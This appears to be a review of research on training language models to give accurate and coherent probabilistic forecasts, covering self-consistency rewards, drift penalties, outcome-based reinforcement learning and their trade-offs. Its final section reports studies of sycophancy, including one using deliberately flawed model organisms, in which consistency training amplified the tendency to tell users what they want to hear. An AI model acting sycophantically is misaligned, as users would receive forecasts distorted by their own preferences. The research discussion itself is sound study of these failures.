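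The theory also predicts failure when the new questions have nothing in common with the pretraining text. The correct answers can then take arbitrarily many bits to describe, in which case the theory guarantees nothing.

Qiu and colleagues tested the idea on a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, with 100 school mathematics problems at a time. In each round, the model answered some problems again after seeing its current answers to others. Over 100 runs of 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. The best round of each run averaged 45.9% and came about halfway through, although picking the best of 40 noisy rounds overstates the peak. Accuracy on separate problems rose from about 30% to 40%. In early trials, some runs collapsed onto a narrow set of answers, so the researchers began drawing half of the new answers from the model's original prompt.

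### Rewarding the majority answer

Reinforcement learning offers a simpler way to reward agreement. The model solves each problem several times, and solutions that reach the most common answer get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. Another version rewards confidence, measured by how far the model's probabilities for each next word are from an even spread over its vocabulary.

Suppose a model faces 100 problems. On 60 of them, it answers correctly 60% of the time. On the other 40, it answers correctly 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 48%. If training on the majority answer makes it always give its most common answer to each problem, accuracy rises to 60%, even though it now gets the 40 harder problems wrong every time.

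*You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues, 2025) compared these rewards with training on correct answers in models of four sizes. The table shows scores on Math 500, a set of competition problems.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Correct answers | Majority vote | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.4 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8 | 57.4 | 53.6 | 47.0 |
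| 3 billion | 54.2 | 64.4 | 63.8 | 59.6 |
| 7 billion | 58.2 | 73.8 | 73.6 | 72.2 |

Training on majority votes worked almost as well as training on correct answers for the largest model, but it destroyed the smallest model's ability to solve the problems. Roy and colleagues found that the smallest model's attempts at a problem often included no correct answer, so the majority was bound to be wrong. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had a starting score of only 3.8, but it already solved 55% of simpler school problems. It was probably far more capable than you would expect from that score, so it is not really an exception.

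Confidence was a less reliable reward even for the larger models. On the school problems, rewarding confidence reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 73.3 to 26.6 and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 81.5 to 78.2. Roy and colleagues prevented the collapse of the smallest model by starting with easy problems, where the majority answer is more often right, and ignoring problems on which no two attempts agreed. With these changes, the model reached 32.8 on Math 500.

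Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, found similar gains over nine tests of mathematics, coding and general ability. Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose from 29.5% to 41.4% when the reward was based on majority voting, 41.0% when it was based on confidence, and 43.9% when it was based on correct answers. Llama-3.2-3B's average rose from 28.0% to 30.9% with majority voting, 28.4% with confidence and 31.5% with correct answers. These averages don't show the instability during training. Accuracy under the confidence reward rose and then collapsed, while the model trained with majority voting soon settled on a single answer to each problem.

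Chen and colleagues' own method rewards the majority answer only if a program can prove it correct in the formal language Lean. When no proof succeeds, it penalizes the majority answer and spreads small rewards over the other answers. Trained this way, all three of their models scored within about a third of a point of what they scored when trained on correct answers.

Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the majority answer when the proof failed. Both Qwen models then scored 0% on AIME 2024, a hard school competition, down from 3.1% and 4.4% before training. They attribute the drop to training that reinforced false consensus. But under their formula, this variant gives the same rewards as plain majority voting, which left the two models at 2.1% and 11.3%. The difference must come from chance or from some unreported detail of the training, so a single run is weak evidence about whether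 majority voting is safe.

Using a second model as the judge is one way to avoid reinforcing a model's own errors. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, reward a response when a second model assigns it high probability. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to follow instructions and had two larger models compare its responses before and after training. The trained version won 71% of the comparisons, against 58% for a version trained on its own confidence. When the model served as its own judge during training, the figure was 63%. Even a judge with random parameters produced 56%, so part of the improvement did not depend on what the judge had learned. The tests used only small models, and a judge that shares the first model's errors will still reward them.

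### What carries over to forecasting

The answer to a mathematics problem follows from the problem itself, and the pretraining text contains corrections to common misconceptions, but the outcome of a question about 2060 is in neither the question nor the text. Training a model to agree with itself could at most bring out the best forecast that the text supports. That might still be valuable, because a model that can guess an author's sex better than people can may also have picked up patterns about wars or technologies that it doesn't use when someone asks for a forecast.

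However, these rewards push the model toward certainty, which suits mathematics but not forecasting. Suppose the best available probability of an event is 70%. If the model answers "yes" in 70% of its attempts, majority voting will train it to say "yes" every time. Read as a forecast of 100%, that answer has an expected Brier score of 0.30, worse than the 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and even the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The probe's penalty for indecision and the confidence reward have the same fault. ICM would label each future event as happening or not, so its labels would describe only one possible future.

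One remedy is to use Qiu and colleagues' sampling procedure to draw many sets of answers in proportion to their probability under the model, then count how often each event happens. If the order of the questions made no difference, as their theory assumes, these frequencies would equal the model's original forecasts for each question alone. The procedure can therefore improve the forecasts only where the model departs from the theory, for instance because other questions clarify what is being asked.

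Forecasting also has the features that caused trouble for the methods Canavan and colleagues tested. Popular opinion about the future may be easier for a model to represent than the actual chances, much as political leaning was easier to represent than factual accuracy. Many questions about rare disasters have the same answer, "no". In a test of detecting malicious computer commands, where at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method ranked a malicious command above a safe one more than 75% of the time. And some questions have no answer the model could know. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political value judgments, the methods were about equally confident on both.

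In the test with malicious commands, a probe trained on labelled examples of a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 87% with the 70B model but only 67% with the 8B model. This gives some reason to hope that skill learned from questions that resolve soon will transfer to distant ones. Combining such labels with the unsupervised loss helped only sometimes.

Labels also help researchers decide when to stop. Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping when accuracy starts to fall, which researchers can detect only by grading some of the answers. With a forecaster, they could grade only its answers to questions that resolve soon, and its forecasts for 2060 might start getting worse long before those answers do.

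## Experiments that train models to give coherent probabilities

Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself on mathematics problems teaches it to settle on one answer, but a forecaster needs coherent probabilities that stay short of certainty. Few teams have trained language models directly to produce such probabilities. More have trained forecasters on outcomes alone, and one of these teams then checked whether the forecasts had also become more coherent.

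In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson reported an early success. According to Andrews, self-training made language models' probabilities more coherent, but those models had learned from synthetic data. The result doesn't show whether training for coherence also improves forecasts of real events.

### Penalizing drift in repeated answers

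*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule for coherence over time to a model that answers the same question many times in a row. The model receives no new information between answers, so its probabilities should not rise or fall on average, which mathematicians call the martingale property.

The model answered multiple-choice questions rather than making forecasts. The prompt asked it for a long list of answers, one letter per line, with each letter drawn at random according to the model's probability for each option. Because there were only four or five letters, Kim and colleagues could read off the exact probability of each one at every line. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities shifted a lot over roughly the first five lines and then settled.

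The training loss moves the early probabilities toward the later ones. For two lines, the loss is

−Σ p_later(a) log p_earlier(a), added up over the options a.

The later probabilities are averages over several continuations of the list, and training treats them as fixed targets. Suppose there are two options, and the model gives option A 50% on the first line and an average of 70% on the sixth. The loss is 0.69 if the first line stays at 50% and falls to its minimum of 0.61 if the first line rises to 70%, whether or not A is correct.

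Kim and colleagues prove that a small loss limits the drift. If the divergence between the later and earlier probabilities is at most ε for every pair of lines, no option's probability can drift by more than √(ε/2). For ε = 0.005, the limit is 5 percentage points. The proof assumes that the averages over continuations are accurate and that training has reached such a small divergence.

Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on questions from CSQA, a test of common sense. The training sets were small, with 20 groups of answer lists for Llama and 12 for OLMo, and each group covered one question. Drift fell substantially in both models on CSQA and on two tests not used in training, ARC (school science) and TinyMMLU (academic knowledge). The paper shows the reduction in graphs but does not give numbers.

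The table compares three ways of getting probabilities from each model. In the two list methods, the prompt also included five "seed" answers that the model had given earlier when asked the question normally. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its share of correct answers, so lower is better.

| Model and test | Accuracy, asked once | Accuracy, list, untrained | Accuracy, list, trained | Calibration error, asked once | Calibration error, list, untrained | Calibration error, list, trained |
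|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TinyMMLU | 61.2% | 61.2% | 62.2% | 0.246 | 0.128 | 0.157 |
| Llama, ARC | 80.5% | 80.7% | 80.5% | 0.125 | 0.126 | 0.085 |
| Llama, CSQA | 78.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 0.107 | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| OLMo, TinyMMLU | 52.2% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 0.335 | 0.151 | 0.299 |
| OLMo, ARC | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 0.194 | 0.148 | 0.192 |
| OLMo, CSQA | 75.0% | 73.0% | 77.0% | 0.184 | 0.236 | 0.159 |

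Kim and colleagues correctly say their methods improve coherence "without sacrificing accuracy", but accuracy did not improve either. Averaged over the six rows, it is 70.2% when the model is asked once and 70.3% after training. The tests had only 100 or 200 questions, so differences of a point or two in a single row could easily be due to chance.

The calibration results are less clear. In all six rows, the trained models were better calibrated than the untrained models asked once, but they were better than the untrained models with the list prompt in only three. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the prompt. When untrained Llama was asked once on TinyMMLU, its logarithmic loss was 5.49, which suggests it was sometimes almost certain of a wrong answer. The list prompt alone reduced the loss to 1.07, and after training it was 1.27. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that reducing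 drift doesn't reliably improve calibration.

Without the seed answers, the untrained Llama's accuracy on CSQA fell to 50% under the list prompt. All the accuracy figures for the trained models were measured with seed answers.

A model that gave every option the same probability on every line would have no drift. The trained models did not do this, perhaps because the training was so light. Longer training might give a different result, and so might forecasting questions, for which the model has no well-learned answer.

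### Coherence after training on outcomes

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a forecaster on outcomes, with no reward for coherence, and then measured its coherence.

Chandak and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before it answers. A language model wrote questions from about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025, and a second model filtered them, leaving 52,183. A typical question is who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by a given date. They added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Filtering mattered because over 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse.

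For the news questions, the model names its best guess and a probability q that the guess is right. The reward is 1 + 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the guess has a true probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p + 2pq − q²,

which is highest at q = p, so honesty pays. The first term is a bonus for accuracy. Without it, an honest guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.01, and a model trained that way answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. With the bonus, the same guess has an expected reward of 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

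The trained model, OpenForecaster-8B, had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 held-out questions from May to August 2025. Chandak and colleagues then gave it the question sets that Paleka and colleagues had written about events up to 2028.

The main text reports that coherence improved by 44% on the arbitrage metric and 19% on the frequentist metric, but the detailed results in the appendix show improvements of only 15% and 4%. The appendix figures are safer to use because they match the averages of the individual checks.

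| Check | Arbitrage, before | Arbitrage, after | Frequentist, before | Frequentist, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.063 | 0.037 |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.048 | 0.029 |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.157 | 0.131 |
| But | 0.040 | 0.027 | 0.234 | 0.202 |
| AndOr | 0.033 | 0.025 | 0.205 | 0.187 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.041 | 0.034 | 0.240 | 0.195 |
| Cond | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.227 | 0.222 |
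| Or | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.094 | 0.120 |
| CondCond | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.256 | 0.258 |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | 0.198 | 0.271 |
| All ten | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.172 | 0.165 |

Cond and CondCond, which earlier tracked accuracy most closely across models, hardly changed. Negation got worse, with its arbitrage penalty rising from about the penalty for answering 60% to both P and not-P to about the penalty for answering 62% to both. Without Negation, the average improvements are 25% and 9%.

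Chandak and colleagues don't explain the change in Negation. Perhaps most of the yes-or-no training questions resolved "no", and the model learned to lower its forecasts for both P and not-P. If so, the two forecasts should now tend to add up to less than 100%, which would be easy to check. The comparison involves only one model before and after one training run, so chance may explain some of the smaller changes.

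### Gains in accuracy from outcome rewards

Outcome rewards have a much clearer effect on accuracy. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 generated questions. On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, the model's Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190 and its calibration error from 0.089 to 0.062. OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, had a Brier score of 0.202, and the market had 0.151.

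The score of 0.190 comes from combining seven forecasts, which improves scores even without training. But a second training method reached 0.192, apparently without combining forecasts, so training probably accounts for most of the gain.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues separated the two effects more clearly. On 293 Metaculus questions, the untrained Qwen3-32B scored 0.247. Taking the median of seven of its forecasts improved this only to 0.239, while a single forecast from the trained model scored 0.179. On 500 questions generated from news, training improved the score from 0.243 to 0.198.

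Training on outcomes can also go wrong. A common algorithm that divides rewards by their spread led the 14-billion-parameter model to put 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many at exactly 0 or 1. Removing the division cut this share to 8%, but the model then sometimes switched between English and Chinese or produced gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text and showed the model each question only once, because a second pass would have taught it the outcomes.

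Neither of these two papers measured coherence, so of the three, only Chandak and colleagues' experiment shows how outcome training affects it.

### Why accuracy brings only some coherence

The best available probabilities are coherent, so forecasts close to them must be nearly coherent too. If a forecaster is never more than 5 points from the best available probability, its forecasts for P and not-P must sum to between 90% and 110%. But coherent forecasts can be far from the best available probabilities, as the fair-coin forecaster shows.

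Today's forecasters are too inaccurate for this limit to rule out large violations. Suppose Polymarket's prices were the best available probabilities. The trained 14-billion-parameter model would then have an avoidable error of 0.190 − 0.151 = 0.039 per question. If its average error were the same on negated questions, the avoidable error for a pair would be 0.078. The squared violation can be at most twice that, so the probabilities of P and not-P could still add up to almost 40 points more or less than 100%.

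A forecaster at this level can therefore become more accurate and less coherent at the same time, and OpenForecaster-8B's results on Negation are an example. Outcome training guarantees coherence only as the remaining error becomes small.

### Adding a coherence penalty to outcome training

A mixed reward could score forecasts on outcomes where they exist and on coherence everywhere else. Andrews proposes using the sure loss as the coherence term.

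Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a country adopts a carbon tax by the end of 2027 and a 20% chance that it does so by the end of 2050. These forecasts are incoherent because the first event implies the second. A bettor can guarantee a profit of 0.05 by selling half a ticket on the 2027 event and buying half a ticket on the 2050 event. The bettor's stakes also determine how training adjusts the forecasts. A small increase in a forecast lowers the guaranteed profit in proportion to the amount of that ticket the bettor buys, or raises it in proportion to the amount sold. Since the two stakes here are equal, the penalty on this profit pushes the 2027 forecast down and the 2050 forecast up equally hard.

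With the coherence penalty alone, the two forecasts would both be 25%. Suppose that 30% is the best available probability for 2027 and that training also includes outcomes for many similar questions. The outcome reward then moves the 2027 forecast back to 30%, and the coherence penalty raises the 2050 forecast to 30% as well, which satisfies both terms.

This is the most favourable case for the weaker version of the proposal, because accuracy on a question that resolves soon has corrected a forecast for 2050. But the correction stops at 30%, even if the best available probability for 2050 is 70%. Such links usually limit a distant forecast without determining it, as with the reactor licence.

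Andrews has not tested the proposal. Yuan and colleagues train a model to optimize a weighted mix of accuracy and coherence, but it is a small model that revises another model's forecasts.

The closest result that Andrews cites is about consumer choice. Under a consistency rule from economics, someone who has shown a preference for one basket of goods over another should not choose the second at prices where the first would have cost less. In 2026, Aguiar and Kashaev trained a general model for predicting sequences of numbers on synthetic data that obeyed this rule, and its predictions of consumers' choices improved substantially. Because the rule described the people whose choices the model had to predict, learning it gave the model information about them. A forecaster can't get such information about the actual world from the laws of probability, because they are true in every possible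 world.

### Using related questions and later forecasts

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* suggests training on subquestions that share causes with the main question. If the main question is who will win an election, a subquestion might ask whether a candidate will lead the polls in October. Unlike a coherence check, these subquestions give the model more outcomes to learn from. A language model could write them either from what was known at the time of the forecast or with hindsight. A subquestion written with hindsight may hint at the main question's answer if it asks about something that turned out to be decisive.

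The paper's evidence comes from a forecasting contest on Metaculus, where the winning system considered alternatives that the question had left out. When asked whether the first quarter of negative growth would come in the fall, it also considered the summer and the winter. Considering these alternatives while answering improved its forecasts, but the system wasn't trained on them, and the paper reports no training run with subquestions.

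The same paper proposes another way to train on questions that have not resolved, which is to use a later forecast as the label for an earlier one. Suppose someone asks in December whether a rocket will reach orbit by June, and a test in February will reveal a lot. Let π be the chance that the test succeeds, and let β and α be the chances of reaching orbit after a successful and a failed test. The right forecast in December is

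πβ + (1 − π)α.

With π = 0.6, β = 0.8 and α = 0.2, this is 0.56. Labels from outcomes would be 1 or 0, with an average of 0.56 and a variance of 0.56 × 0.44 ≈ 0.246. Labels from correct February forecasts would be 0.8 or 0.2, with the same average but a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6² ≈ 0.086. To estimate the average with a standard error of 5 percentage points, the trainer would need about 100 similar questions with outcomes, but only about 35 with February forecasts.

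This advantage depends on the later forecasts being right on average. If they are 10 points too high, the labels average 0.66, and adding more questions won't correct this error. The paper compares the labels in simulations but does not train a forecaster on later forecasts.

Kim and colleagues' loss has the same form, since it also trains an earlier answer to match a later one, but in their case real news arrives between December and February, so the later forecast can contain information that the earlier one lacked. For a question about 2060, the same method could train a model's 2027 forecast to match its 2028 forecast, its 2028 forecast to match its 2029 forecast, and so on. Each step might pass useful news back to earlier forecasts. But there is no outcome to check the forecasts against until 2060, and a forecaster that repeated the same arbitrary number every year would match its later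 forecasts perfectly.

Halawi and colleagues (2024) trained a model using a related mix of outcomes and market prices, but without a coherence term. If the market gave an event 60% and it happened, they treated any forecast between 60% and 75% as correct. This reduces the noise of a single outcome, but it requires both a market price and a resolved question.

### From near questions to distant ones

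The case for using coherence alongside outcomes depends on whether skill carries over from questions that resolve soon to those that don't. Chandak and colleagues offer some indirect evidence by testing transfer between yes-or-no and open-ended questions. They trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 examples of one type, the other, or half of each. The open-ended score, which is higher for better forecasts, rose from −0.009 to 0.086 with open-ended training, 0.065 with the mixture, and only 0.004 with yes-or-no training. Open-ended training alone also did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

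If learning transfers so poorly between two formats, it may not transfer from forecasting weeks ahead to forecasting decades ahead. Accuracy also fell from month to month over the four-month test, for the trained model and the others.

Nobody has yet shown that adding coherence links improves this transfer. Researchers could test this by training one model on outcomes within a month and another on the same outcomes plus coherence links to questions a year away, then comparing the models' accuracy on those questions after a year. As the events up to 2028 in the existing question sets resolve, researchers can also check whether OpenForecaster-8B became more accurate on the questions where it had become more coherent.

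### A reward for sound research

Rewards that don't depend on outcomes can improve a forecaster. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to research questions on the web in stages and summarize its evidence and current probabilities after each stage. A second model, GLM-5.2, scored each stage, without access to the outcome, on the choice of searches, treatment of evidence, reasoning, basis for the probabilities and quality of the summary. The reward was the average score, between 0 and 1, or −1 if the stage contained a serious fault such as an invented fact.

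After learning the procedure from example sessions, the model scored 0.192 on 229 resolved questions from ForecastBench. Training with the reward then improved this to 0.151 under one algorithm and 0.176 under another. On 126 Polymarket questions, the better version scored 0.147 and the market scored 0.134. The judge scored 0.174 on the same questions, so the model did more than learn to forecast as well as its judge.

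The results depended heavily on the setup. When the model worked in one continuous session and received a single reward at the end, training with the algorithm that had done best barely changed the model's ForecastBench score, from 0.198 to 0.197, and made its Polymarket forecasts worse.

Chai and colleagues prove that scoring each stage can give the same average training signal as scoring the outcome, with less noise, if each score equals the outcome reward expected at that point. A coherence reward doesn't meet this condition, because an uninformed forecaster can get the maximum reward. A judge that checks whether the evidence supports the probability can at least distinguish an uninformed forecaster from an informed one.

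Better research is a less certain explanation for the improvement. In a preliminary study of 150 research sessions on 30 questions, sessions with reasoning errors reached the right answer about as often as sessions without them. Chai and colleagues take this to mean that people can't detect bad reasoning from outcomes. It could also mean that the errors they looked for have little effect on accuracy, though 30 questions are too few to tell.

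### The missing comparison

The most useful experiment would train copies of the same forecaster with an outcome reward, a coherence reward and a mixture of the two, then score them all on the same later questions. None of the studies by Kim, Chandak, Turtel, Chai and their colleagues did this. Kim and colleagues' drift penalty did not change accuracy, while the outcome rewards improved Brier scores by 0.025 to 0.068. But the drift penalty was tested on multiple-choice questions with known answers and with far less training, so these results are weak evidence of how the two rewards would compare on forecasts.

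Such a comparison would need many resolved questions. In Turtel and colleagues' test on 1,265 questions, a difference of 0.011 between their model and o1 was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. Since the number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, detecting a gain of 0.005 from adding coherence would take about 6,000. Copies of the same model make similar errors, which should reduce this number somewhat.

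Another useful comparison would be a copy of the model trained only to give the same answer to reworded questions. If that copy improved as much as the one trained on the full set of coherence checks, the gain would probably come from removing noise, and the logical relations between questions would have added little.

### Side effects

Consistency training can also make a model worse in ways that a coherence score doesn't detect. Pres and colleagues describe sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as a failure of consistency, because a model's answer to a factual question shouldn't depend on which answer the user seems to prefer. Several teams have therefore trained models to give the same answer with and without hints of the user's preference.

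But Pres and colleagues also cite *Consistency training can entrench misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), which found that consistency training can amplify sycophancy. The finding comes from "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it, so it doesn't show how common the effect is in ordinary models.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance when asked neutrally and 70% when the user sounds confident that it will happen. Either 40% or 70% would satisfy a consistency reward, as long as the forecaster gives the same answer both times. If training moves the neutral answer toward 70%, the user's opinion will affect the forecasts given to everybody. Holding the neutral answer fixed would prevent this, provided the trainer knows which answer to trust.

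In forecasting, however, a user's opinion is sometimes evidence. A forecast of whether a factory will open on time should not change because the user has a good feeling about it, but it should change if the user works there and has seen the unfinished roof. A model trained too broadly to ignore what users believe might ignore the user in both cases. Pres and colleagues list this kind of rigidity as an open question, along with the risk that a model will learn to avoid contradictions by giving overly cautious answers.

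One safeguard they suggest is to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour, which preserves its mistakes as well as its knowledge. Kim and colleagues similarly warn that their own method stabilizes a model's beliefs whether or not they are true.
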